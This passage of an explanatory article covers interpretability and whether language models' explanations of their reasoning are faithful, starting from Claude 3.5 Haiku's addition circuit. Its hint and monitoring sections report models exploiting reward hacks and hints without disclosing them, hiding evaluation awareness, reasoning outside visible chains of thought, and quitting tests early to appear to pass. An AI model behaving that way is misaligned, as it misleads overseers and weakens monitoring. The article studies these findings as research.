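# Recovering a Model's Internal Algorithm When Its Own Explanation Is Wrong

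## What a language model computes and what it says it did

A language model is a neural network that produces text, whether a sum or an essay, by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Training, rather than a programmer, creates the procedures behind these predictions by adjusting a very large set of numbers until they predict text well. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to reconstruct these procedures in terms a person can follow. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to turning a compiled program back into source code. A model's own explanation of its reasoning is much easier to get and reads well, but it can be wrong even when the result it explains is right.

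### Adding 36 and 59

The best-known example is a two-digit sum. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model Anthropic released in October 2024, completes the prompt "calc: 36+59=" with 95. They drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on that prompt. A feature is roughly a pattern inside the network that represents some property of the input or of the intended output.

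The graph has two parallel pathways. One works with approximate sizes, where a feature for adding a number near 57 feeds a feature for adding numbers near 36 and 60, which in turn feeds a feature for a sum near 92. The other pathway works only with final digits. One of its features acts like an entry in a memorized addition table, responding when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 and promoting answers that end in 5. Neither pathway determines the answer alone, but together they favor 95, which is three away from 92, over the next candidate, 85, which is seven away. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025), the companion paper on the method, also identifies a path of intermediate precision and reports that almost no feature represents the complete sum until the very last layers.

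The researchers also asked the model for the sum in a conversation, requesting a one-word answer, and then asked how it had worked it out. The model replied that it had "added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1" and then added the tens, 3+5+1=9, to reach 95. This is the method children learn at school. Lindsey and colleagues traced the 95 in this longer exchange too and found the same set of features as in the bare prompt, which suggests that the conversational format had not made the model switch to the school method.

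The reply is partly right, since the network does combine the 6 and the 9 to get a final 5. The two procedures differ at the carry. In the school method, the tens digit depends on a carry from the ones, so the ones must be added first. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the ones digits, the whole final-digit pathway weakened but the estimate near 92 stayed mostly intact, which is hard to reconcile with a carry passing from that pathway to the estimate. Still, the evidence that the network did not carry is weaker than the evidence for the steps it did perform. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the same research, the method captures only a fraction of the total computation even on short prompts, so it could in principle have missed something resembling a carry.

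Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a model may add in one way and describe another because it learns the two skills differently. It learns to explain arithmetic by producing text like the many human explanations in its training data. To do arithmetic, it has to get the digits right within a fixed number of internal steps, and backpropagation, the procedure that adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its errors, favors whatever internal method achieves this. Nothing in this process rewards a match between that method and the explanation. This is a conjecture about training, and Anthropic writes that the mismatch "may reflect" the difference.

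### Inside a forward pass

A model's explanation of what it did is correct only if it matches what the model computed, so this section first describes that computation. Claude and nearly all its competitors are transformers, a type of network that takes in text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words, and special characters. The model first converts each token into a long list of numbers, called its embedding. The lists then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96), and each layer processes them in two stages.

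The first stage is attention. An attention layer contains several heads, each of which moves information between positions in the text by reading from one token's list and writing into another's. In the second stage, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately with many neurons. Each neuron adds up weighted inputs and responds if the total is high enough.

Neither stage overwrites what came before. Each adds its output to a running total, which Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream. If x₀ is the embedding at some position, and aₖ and mₖ are what attention and the MLP contribute there at layer k, then the stream after layer L is

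x_L = x₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a_L + m_L).

The stream carries results from earlier layers to later ones and does no processing of its own. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary and uses the scores to pick the next token. One complete run is called a forward pass. The numbers computed inside the network during a forward pass are its activations. They vary with the input, while the weights used to compute them stay fixed after training.

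This design partly explains why Haiku needs an addition table. Attention can bring information about both numbers to the position of the equals sign, where a neuron can add up a contribution from each. But Ameisen and colleagues show that no neuron can detect a particular sum from these contributions in a single step. Suppose a neuron responds to both 1+4 and 2+3, as a detector for "the sum is 5" should. Its totals for those two problems add up to the same amount as its totals for 1+3 and 2+4, because both pairs use the same four contributions. If the first two totals are positive, at least one of the others must be positive too, so the neuron also responds to a sum of 4 or 6. The network therefore has to compute narrower intermediate results first, such as "one ends in 6, the other in 9".

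### Features, superposition and circuits

Some neurons stand for one thing, but many stand for several. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in an image-recognition network that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The researchers looked for a common element and found none. Neurons like this make connections hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single connection between them stands for 25 possible relations. Olah and colleagues therefore took the basic unit to be the feature, which they defined as a direction, or a particular weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, with a single neuron as a special case.

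The usual explanation for neurons with several meanings is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced it deliberately in very small networks. In one setup, a network stores five features of unequal importance in only two dimensions and reconstructs them. When all the features are active most of the time, the network gives the two most important ones their own directions and drops the rest. As the features become rarer, such networks begin to store extra ones in directions that overlap. This causes interference, since one active feature looks like faint activity in the features it overlaps with. When features are rare, the interference does little harm, because overlapping features are seldom active together and the network can filter out the faint signals.

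Because of superposition, anyone who wants to read a large model must first find its features. The features in the addition example came from a replacement model, a more readable network with 30 million features that imitates the original's MLP layers. Features can also be found in other ways. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports the same ones-digit and tens-digit features among the plain neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Researchers have not settled on exactly what counts as a feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues considered three working definitions without committing to any, and Lindsey and colleagues concede that their own notion is still "fuzzy".

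Olah and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the network, made up of features and the weighted connections between them. Many later researchers use larger parts, such as whole attention heads and MLP layers, and judge the subgraph by its performance. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) use the word for any small set of parts and connections that can match most, or at least a good part, of the whole model's performance on a task. They add that the definition depends on the method, and that circuits vary with how an analyst divides up the network and measures success.

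### Interventions

A feature that is active whenever a model adds a 6 to a 9 might be a cause of the answer or a by-product. To tell which, researchers change an activation in the middle of a forward pass and see what else changes. Ameisen and colleagues took the features for a number ending in 6 in "36+59" and set them to the negative of their normal values. The model then answered 98 with confidence. The tens digit was still 9, and the 8 is what one would get by adding 9 to itself. But when they instead suppressed the features for the final 9, the model answered 91, where the same logic predicts 92. The researchers warn against reading much into such "numerology".

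Lindsey and colleagues found a cleaner case in text with no visible sum. The same 6-and-9 feature was active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, at the point where the model predicts the year. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, which ends in 8 as 9 plus 9 does.

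The replacement activation can also come from another input, which is called activation patching. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe it as three forward passes. The first runs the original prompt and stores the activations. The second runs an altered prompt that lacks the information of interest. In the third, the researcher reruns one of the prompts, replaces one component's activation with its activation from the other run, and lets the rest of the network proceed as usual. Putting an altered activation into the original run tests whether the component is necessary for the behavior, and putting an original activation into the altered run tests whether it is sufficient.

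### Where the explanation comes from

Haiku's account of carrying the 1 is a post-hoc explanation, one that a model gives after its answer. A chain of thought, by contrast, is reasoning that a model writes before its answer, so the answer may draw on it. When asked how it got 95, the model processes the whole conversation, including that answer, and predicts the first token of a reply. It adds that token to the text and predicts the next, and so on, using one forward pass per token.

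These passes can produce a good explanation without drawing on the computation that produced the answer. The text already contains the sum, the result and a request for the method, so anyone who has read enough schoolbooks could describe the usual method. A network that had added the numbers quite differently could write the same sentence. Such an explanation is plausible, but it is faithful only if it correctly describes what produced the answer. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) likewise describes explanations given on request as often plausible but possibly unrelated to the computation behind the decision.

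The later passes can still use the earlier work, because attention heads can read activations from earlier positions, including the one where the network worked out 95. The network doesn't have to use this information, but in some cases it may. In the experiments in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested, showed the most awareness of their own internal states.

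Transcripts alone don't show whether a model used its internal record of what caused an answer when it explained that answer. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions preceded by a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. Across 2,116 questions, the sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models. When asked afterwards why they had chosen it, three of the four models in the study credited the expert in 1.8 percent of cases or fewer, and the fourth did so in 6.4 percent. The explanations plainly leave out the main cause, but the passes that produced them may either have not used the model's internal record of the expert's opinion or have used it without mentioning it. The resulting text would look the same in both cases. Eftekharizadeh examined the models'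 internals but could not determine which had happened.

### What a recovered account would need

The alternative is to set aside the model's explanation and work from its activations. The aim is a recovered account, which consists of an algorithm that a person can read and a mapping from its steps to the parts of the network that carry them out. The addition example suggests that this is feasible, but addition is a favorable case, and it tends to obscure the differences between three questions that need separate answers.

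Some of a network's computations may not have a readable description. Two-digit addition has a short one that uses concepts people had already named, such as the ones digit and the approximate size. But the process a network uses to judge the tone of a letter may not have a description much shorter than the network itself.

Even if such an account exists, it may not be the only one. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five small open models, all for the task of copying a token from earlier in a sequence. The circuits differed in their connections, even between repeated runs under the same conditions, but performed the same function. Two analysts could therefore produce different diagrams and both be right about the mechanism. It is harder to say whether they could also produce two incompatible algorithms that each pass every test.

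A unique and readable account might well exist but take too much work to find and check in a large model. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and Anthropic estimated that each circuit takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. Conversely, an account that is easy to find and survives its tests may have a rival that nobody has looked for.

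## When a stated explanation is unfaithful

Haiku's account of carrying the 1 is plausible whether or not it is faithful. Researchers who study explanations of AI systems distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to a person, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process behind the output.

### What faithfulness means

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg (2020) argued for separating faithfulness from plausibility because much earlier work had conflated them. Evaluators commonly ask people to rate explanations, or compare a model's explanation with one a person wrote. Both methods measure plausibility. Raters who do not know how the model works cannot tell from an explanation's text whether it describes the model, and agreement with a human explanation shows only that the model explains things as people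 do. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) review research in which people often found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong.

Faithfulness also differs from honesty, because people can honestly report false beliefs about their own minds. A language model's explanation would be dishonest only if the model represented the true cause of its answer and produced a report that contradicted it. If the model doesn't represent that cause, or doesn't use that information when writing the explanation, a false report is a confabulation, which is just as unfaithful but not a lie. Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that language models lack access to the processes behind their outputs, which would make every false report a confabulation. Their claim is stronger than the evidence allows, since attention heads can read activations from earlier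 positions.

Whether an explanation is faithful also doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. Suppose a child works out 36+59 by adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5, forgetting the carry and adding 3 and 5 to get 85. If the child then reports exactly those steps, the explanation is faithful even though the answer is wrong. A faithful explanation of a wrong answer is useful because it shows where the error is. Haiku, by contrast, gave a correct answer and an unfaithful explanation.

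Jacovi and Goldberg also argued against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out most of the computation. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls explanations "by nature, simplified and potentially imprecise approximations" of a model's workings. A strict standard would make every explanation unfaithful, and the term "unfaithful" would be useless. How far an explanation departs from the computation, and in what way, therefore matters more than whether it departs at all.

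### Four ways to fail

If a model's explanation of its answer is faithful, changing a fact the explanation cites should tend to change the answer, and changing things it leaves out should have little effect. Explanations can fail to meet this standard in four ways.

An explanation can be unfaithful because it omits a cause. When models in Eftekharizadeh's experiment followed an expert's wrong suggestion without mentioning the expert, their explanations implied that they would have chosen the same option without the suggestion, but in most cases they would not have. Every explanation omits something, so an omission is a failure only when the missing cause made a difference that the person asking would want to know about.

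A stated explanation can also invent a cause. Suppose a model rejects a loan application and cites the applicant's short employment history, but would have rejected the same application with a long one. The applicant's employment history really is short, but it had no influence on the decision. Omission and invention tend to occur together, because an explanation that leaves out the real cause still has to give some other reason.

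A model's explanation can describe a different algorithm from the one the model used, even though both give the same outputs. The school method of addition and the method that Lindsey and colleagues recovered from Haiku both give 95 for 36 + 59. If two methods agree on every pair of numbers, an analyst can't tell from the answers which one the model used and has to look at the intermediate steps.

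Finally, an explanation can describe the right algorithm too coarsely. "I added the two numbers" is true of Haiku but useless to anyone who wants to know how it added them. The explanation leads to few expectations, though none of them are false. Whether it is too coarse depends on the question, and it is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the model multiplied.

### Was the carried 1 false?

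Haiku's reply can reasonably be defended as a justification, which is often what people want when they ask "how did you get that?" A teacher who asks it wants to see that the pupil can support the answer, and worked solutions in textbooks show that a result is right without recording how anyone first reached it. Haiku's reply is faultless as a justification because each step is valid arithmetic. Mathematicians do much the same when they publish a proof that looks little like the way they found the theorem, and nobody accuses them of misreporting.

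The defense holds only as long as nobody uses the reply as a description of what the model did. But the reply is worded as one, in the past tense, and a reader who takes it that way will form false expectations. For example, they would expect a disturbance in the ones column to spread to the tens through the carry, but Ameisen and colleagues did not see this in their suppression experiment.

The two methods should also produce different mistakes. Someone who drops a carry gets an answer ten too low, and only in sums that need a carry. In the recovered method, the possible answers with the right final digit are ten apart, so the network should get the right answer as long as its estimate is off by less than five. A worse estimate would give an answer ten too high or ten too low, whether or not the sum needs a carry. A user who believed Haiku's reply would look for errors only in sums that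 need a carry, and could miss errors in the others.

The reply is therefore a valid justification but, on current evidence, a partly false description of Haiku's method. It is less clear whether the reply is a confabulation, because nobody has shown that Haiku lacked access to its method when it wrote the reply.

A description of how a network adds has to match something about its intermediate steps, as well as its inputs and outputs. Otherwise, every correct method of adding would count as a description of every other. This requirement still applies if one argues that the school method is correct at a coarser level of detail, on the grounds that the network's estimate of the total already includes the contribution of the ones digits and so the network performs a carry in effect.

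### People who misreport their reasons

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) presents evidence that people also describe mental processes they did not use. In one study, passers-by in a shop were asked which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, yet people preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when the experimenters suggested it. In another study, students memorized word pairs before naming products. Pairs such as "ocean" and "moon" made them more likely to name Tide as a detergent. Across all the word pairs, the share of answers that the pairs were meant to prompt doubled from 10 to 20 percent. Students explained that Tide was the best-known brand, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

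Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments, and explain them using shared theories about what usually causes such judgments. To support this, they described some of their experiments to people who had not taken part. These people guessed much the same causes that the participants had reported, and made similar mistakes. Lindsey and colleagues' conjecture about Haiku is similar, except that the model draws on human explanations in its training data instead of shared theories.

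Critics thought the conclusion too broad. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller (1978) pointed out that such effects show up only when one compares many people. Each shopper chose once and could not know what they would have chosen if the stockings had been in a different order. Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) doubted that position was the cause the shoppers should have reported. A shopper who works from left to right and favors the latest pair if it seems no worse will tend to choose one on the right, but the immediate reason for the choice is the comparison. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon (1980) thought that accuracy depends heavily on when people report. People who think aloud during a task describe what currently occupies their attention, often reliably, while a general question afterwards about why they did something encourages guessing. This is roughly the difference between a chain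 of thought and a post-hoc explanation.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) got people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to pick the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then handed over the chosen picture and asked for reasons, but for three of the pairs used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the switches, even counting those who voiced suspicion only afterwards. When they missed a switch, they explained the supposed choice with about as much detail and certainty as their real ones. Some pointed to features, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

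This effect, which the researchers named choice blindness, shows that people can fluently give a reason that didn't cause their choice. It doesn't show that they do this when nobody has tricked them, since real and invented reasons might sound alike but be produced differently. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with an interviewer who first helped some participants recall in detail how they had decided. Those participants detected 80 percent of the switches, compared with 33 percent without the help. People's poor access to their own reasons may therefore be partly due to how they are asked.

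### Hints that change answers

Experimenters can make a cleaner comparison with language models than with shoppers. They can ask the same model the same question with and without a suspected influence, and the model keeps no memory between attempts.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) used this design on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, both now superseded. The models wrote a chain of thought before answering multiple-choice questions. In one version, the prompt contained worked examples whose correct answer was always option (A). In another, the user said they thought a particular option was right. Across 13 tasks, these biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias.

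One question asked whether "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" is a plausible sentence about sport. Without the bias, the model wrote that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of soccer, and it correctly judged the sentence plausible. When the examples all favored (A), which here meant "implausible", it wrote that the phrase was uncommon in soccer and that "eighteen" probably referred to a yard line in some other sport. This explanation omits the bias and makes a false claim about soccer instead. The false claim may still have led to the answer, since the bias could have acted earlier by steering what the model wrote. If so, the explanation helped cause the answer but hides the bias that shaped it.

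Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, did better on a similar test, though not well. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) added six kinds of hints to questions, ranging from a user's suggestion to a statement that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer (summarized in Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, 2025). They counted only cases in which the model switched to the hinted option, and corrected for switches that would have happened by chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. The chains of thought that left out the hint were on average longer than the ones that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

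Chen and colleagues also trained models in settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned reward. The models learned to exploit the hint on more than 99 percent of prompts, but in most of the settings they mentioned it less than 2 percent of the time.

### Reasoning that newer models leave unwritten

Training on the written reasoning itself can make such omissions more common. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates this effect from an existing small training run, not part of any production model, that had put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Google looked at reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in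 the solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

The written reasoning alone would have suggested that the model was taking fewer shortcuts in this run. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26 percent as the signs of them, the unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled, while those the model admitted fell by only about a tenth. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the thoughts, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. The evidence is still one small run and one comparison, and it relies on recognizing a shortcut from the solution when the reasoning doesn't mention it.

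Anthropic has looked for unwritten reasoning by examining its models' internals. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of automated behavioral audits. A judge then scored, from 1 to 10, how far an internal awareness of being tested had shaped the model's behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of transcripts scored 6 or higher, the level at which the internal readouts connect the awareness to a concrete choice. The figure for the earlier Opus 5.5 was 36 percent. These percentages don't separate awareness that the model also put into words from awareness that appeared only in the readouts, so they don't show how often the model left its awareness unstated. cheema also objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behavior.

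According to Digital Applied (2026), activation readouts indicated that Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model, was aware of being graded in about 24 percent of training episodes in coding environments with a high risk of gaming the grader. The model almost never wrote this down. Like the Mythos 5.2 score, this figure depends on the readouts being right, and a readout is itself an interpretation that needs testing.

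The concern with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is that it can do some of its reasoning without writing it out. *OpenAI's new Astra model has private thoughts* (Chivers, 2026) explains that other leading models keep track of their ideas by writing them down in English in a "scratchpad". Astra reportedly uses a technique called recurrent depth, which lets it operate outside this sequential thinking, according to TechCrunch as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026). In the research literature, the term means sending activations through the same layers several times before the model produces a token. An ordinary transformer has to write out long calculations because its fixed number of layers limits how much it can compute per token, and recurrence loosens that limit.

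In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) reports that safety researchers say Astra reasons less in visible text, and that OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote a 2025 paper asking developers to disclose such changes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a chapter on monitorability, roughly how well an overseer can detect what a model is doing from its reasoning. The chapter includes tests of whether Astra can control its chain of thought and evade monitors. Even if every sentence in such a model's chain of thought were true, it could cover less of the model's work than before.

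### When the written reasoning does drive the answer

Still, a model's answer sometimes depends on its chain of thought. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Tamera Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut a model's reasoning short or inserted a mistake into it, then let the model answer. If the answer changed, the model was relying on the text. The answer often changed on algebra word problems but almost never on easy school science questions, presumably because the model could answer those without writing anything.

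Later experiments by Emmons and colleagues, summarized by METR (2025), a group that evaluates AI models, found that chains of thought were more faithful when the model needed them to complete the task. Turpin's and Chen's experiments hardly test this, because a model can follow their hints without any reasoning. Their low disclosure rates may therefore be weak evidence about faithfulness in a long proof or a large programming task, where the model needs somewhere to store intermediate results. It is uncertain how far this reassurance extends to models with recurrent depth, because they can keep more of those results in their activations.

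Incomplete reasoning can also be informative. *An AI's "thinking" text* (Naru News, 2026) describes 2025 OpenAI research on detecting when an AI quit its software tests early to appear to have passed them. A monitor that saw only the AI's actions caught 60 percent of the cases, while one that also read its reasoning caught 95 percent. Reasoning can help a monitor in this way if it reveals the trick, even if it doesn't fully explain how the model arrived at it.

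Even a chain of thought that fully determines the answer is a faithful account only of which written steps the model used. A model solving a word problem may write "36+59=95" and use the result in its next step. The answer then depends on the written sum, but the sum doesn't show how the network added the two numbers.

### Tests that change what they measure

All of these tests involve changing something and observing the model's answer, but the change can disturb the process under study. For example, Herrewijnen and colleagues cite experiments in which asking a model for an explanation lowered its accuracy, so the decision it explains may not be the one it would otherwise have made. Altered inputs can also cause a refusal or contain artificial patterns that a model can exploit.

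A common test of an explanation is to delete the words it names as important and check whether the model's prediction changes. But models sometimes keep predicting a sentiment even when no words expressing it remain, apparently relying on what they learned in training. An unchanged prediction could therefore mean either that the explanation was wrong about the original text or that the model processed the edited text differently.

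Lanham's tests are open to a similar doubt. A model may silently correct a mistake planted in its reasoning, and its unchanged answer then looks like evidence that it ignored the text. Sun's thesis includes a framework for testing how reliable such measures of chain-of-thought faithfulness are.

Part of this objection doesn't apply to hint experiments, because the added hint is what the model should report. If adding a hint reliably moves answers toward one option, the hint is a cause of that shift, even if it also has other effects. But the result only measures whether the model discloses that hint, so it can't be used as a general rate of faithfulness for prompts without hints.

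Jacovi and Goldberg identified a deeper problem with the assumptions behind many tests of faithfulness. One assumption, as Herrewijnen and colleagues restate it, is that two models make the same predictions "if and only if they use the same reasoning process." Herrewijnen and colleagues object that a language model can give different outputs for the same input on different runs. Addition is a more basic counterexample, since a machine that carries digits and one that combines an estimate of the sum with its final digit can agree on every sum. Changing the prompt can expose an omitted hint or an invented reason, but it cannot distinguish two procedures that always give the same answers. To distinguish them, an experimenter has to intervene on the steps between input and output, after first specifying which network states count as those steps.

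## What it means for a network to run an algorithm

Different algorithms can compute the same function. A machine that adds three numbers, a, b and c, can start with a and b or with b and c and get the same total. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (1996) gives a more extreme example, in which one machine outputs zero for any number it receives, while another runs a long calculation to check whether the number is prime and then outputs zero regardless. To tell such procedures apart, an analyst needs a rule for deciding what a network's intermediate states represent.

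### Marr's three levels

The vision scientist David Marr held that fully understanding an information-processing machine requires understanding it at three levels. The top level is what the machine computes and why. A cash register adds because addition fits the rules of shopping. For instance, the order in which goods reach the cashier must not change the total, and someone who buys an item and returns it should end up paying nothing. The middle level is how the machine represents its inputs and outputs, and the algorithm that turns one into the other. Cash registers usually represent numbers as digits and add the last digits first, carrying when necessary. The bottom level is the physical device that runs the algorithm. A child who adds on paper may use the same algorithm as the register, but with a pencil instead of transistors.

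A language model's internal algorithm belongs on the middle of Marr's three levels. On the top level, Haiku's method and the school method are the same, since both are addition. The bottom level contains only the weights, the activations and the chips that process them. Marr thought the levels were loosely connected, so knowing the function and the hardware narrows down the algorithm but doesn't determine it. Some of his evidence came from mistakes, because different algorithms tend to fail in different ways. He and Tomaso Poggio concluded from experiments on human perception that the brain does not use their first algorithm for matching the images from two eyes. An artificial neural network is easier to study than a brain because researchers can read and change every activation.

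### Implementation as a mapping

The algorithm that adds a and b first stores their sum in an intermediate variable, p, and then computes p+c. A network has only activations, so to claim that it runs this algorithm, an analyst has to supply a mapping, a rule that translates patterns of activation into values of p. The rule might be that p is 9 whenever the activations of a certain group of neurons fall in a certain range.

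Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, look for mappings that are consistent, which means that two routes lead to the same value. On one route, the network computes its next activations and the analyst translates the result. On the other, the analyst translates the earlier activations and then lets the algorithm take the step. If h is the pattern of activation that encodes a and b, N(h) is what the network computes from it, and τ is the translation, consistency requires that

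τ_p(N(h)) = τ_a(h) + τ_b(h).

Philosophers have defined computation in physical systems in much the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) describes a "simple mapping account", on which a system performs a computation if its physical states can be mapped to the computation's states so that changes in one mirror changes in the other. The problem with this definition is that such a mapping is very easy to find.

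### A rock that runs every program

Hilary Putnam used this weakness in 1988 to argue that every ordinary object runs every program. His argument, as Chalmers reconstructs it, first concerns programs that take no input and simply move from state to state. It goes roughly as follows:

1. A system runs a program if some mapping from its physical states to the program's states makes the two sequences match.
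2. An ordinary object, such as a rock, is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because outside influences such as gravity and radiation keep changing it.
3. An analyst can therefore divide any stretch of the rock's history into stages that have no physical state in common.
4. Any collection of physical states may count as a single state of the program.
5. The analyst can therefore label each stage with the state that the program would be in at that step.
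6. Under this mapping the sequences match, so the rock runs the program.

In Putnam's example, a program alternates between two states, A and B, and a rock sits there from 12:00 to 12:07. Putnam divides the seven minutes into seven stages and maps the odd-numbered ones to A and the even-numbered ones to B. Under this mapping, the rock goes through ABABABA, as the program requires.

John Searle (2002), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, first published in 1990, similarly claims that the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same form as the program. He thinks a stricter definition of computation could probably rule this out. His deeper objection is that computational states are "not discovered within the physics, they are assigned to the physics."

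If analysts could choose mappings this freely for language models, Haiku's reply about carrying the 1 would be true, because some labeling of its activations would match the steps of the school method. Some labeling of a rock's physical states would match those steps too.

Chalmers doesn't rely on the obvious objection that Putnam's labels are contrived, because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could support it. A forum post, *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn*, argues instead that arguments like Putnam's fail on grounds of computational complexity. Putnam's construction does require someone other than the rock to run the program, because the analyst can't label the stages without already knowing which state the program would be in at each step.

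### States that did not occur

Chalmers replies that Putnam's mapping covers only what happened on one occasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rock warming in the morning sun. If an analyst labels four successive temperatures 0, 1, 0 and 1, the rock appears to act as a NOT gate that feeds its output back into itself. But in the evening, the same rock at the same temperature might not get any warmer, so the state labeled 0 doesn't reliably lead to the state labeled 1.

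Chalmers argues that a system runs a program only if, were it in a state labeled A, it would move to one labeled B, however it had reached A. This must hold for every transition in the program, including those that never occurred during the run. Putnam's rock reproduces only a trace, the sequence of states from a single run. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, a rejoinder to Chalmers, Bishop (2002) argues only for the weaker claim that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of a program's run. Whether a trace is enough for a mind is a separate dispute, but it is not enough to explain a network, because an explanation should also cover what the network would have answered if an intermediate result had been different.

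Chalmers found that this requirement is easy to meet. For programs that take input, a system needs only the right outputs, a dial with enough settings, and a memory that enters a different state for every possible series of inputs. An analyst can then label each memory state with the state the program would have reached after the same inputs. Once the machine that always outputs zero has such a memory and dial, it counts as running the test for primes.

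Chalmers's remedy was to require more structure. The program's state must have several components, each component must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the transitions must come out right for every combination of values. A system could meet this condition by relabeling alone only if each region recorded the entire previous state. With three components, the system would triple in size at every step and reach about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size after 100 steps. Chalmers suspected that requiring separate regions might be too strict, since computers with virtual memory store the same variable in different places at different times. But he warned that if analysts could define each component by an arbitrary mapping over the whole system, the added structure would be meaningless.

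### From a definition to a test

Causal abstraction is a theory that makes Chalmers's requirement testable on neural networks. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to define implementation. They treat both the network and the algorithm as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. To intervene on a variable is to override its rule, for example by holding it at a chosen value. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if matching interventions have matching effects, or in symbols

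τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i)).

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is an intervention on the network, ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's. Interventions can combine intermediate values that no single input would produce together, so the equation also covers states that would not occur without intervention.

A stricter version, constructive abstraction, requires each variable to have its own group of neurons, much like Chalmers's separate regions. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that without such a condition, agreement between the network and the algorithm under matching interventions may not determine where in the network each variable is.

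Geiger and colleagues give an example with a small network whose weights they chose by hand. It takes two pairs of inputs and decides whether the pairs have the same relation, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. For the first pair, one neuron computes x₁ − x₂ and another computes x₂ − x₁, and each outputs zero if its result is negative. If the inputs are equal, both neurons output zero, and otherwise exactly one of them is positive. Two more neurons do the same for the second pair. The mapping can therefore label a pair "same" when its two activations are equal and "different" when they are not.

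Even an exact causal abstraction can be uninformative. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) observes that a table of a network's inputs and outputs is a causal abstraction of that network, with one variable for the input, one for the output, and none in between. Testing whether a proposed account is a causal abstraction therefore reveals something about the internal algorithm only if the account has intermediate variables.

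### Swapping a partial sum

Researchers cannot try every intervention on a large network, so they test a sample. The usual kind is an interchange intervention, which combines activation patching with a prediction from a candidate algorithm. The analyst runs the network on one input, called the source, and copies the activations that supposedly hold a variable into a run on another input, called the base.

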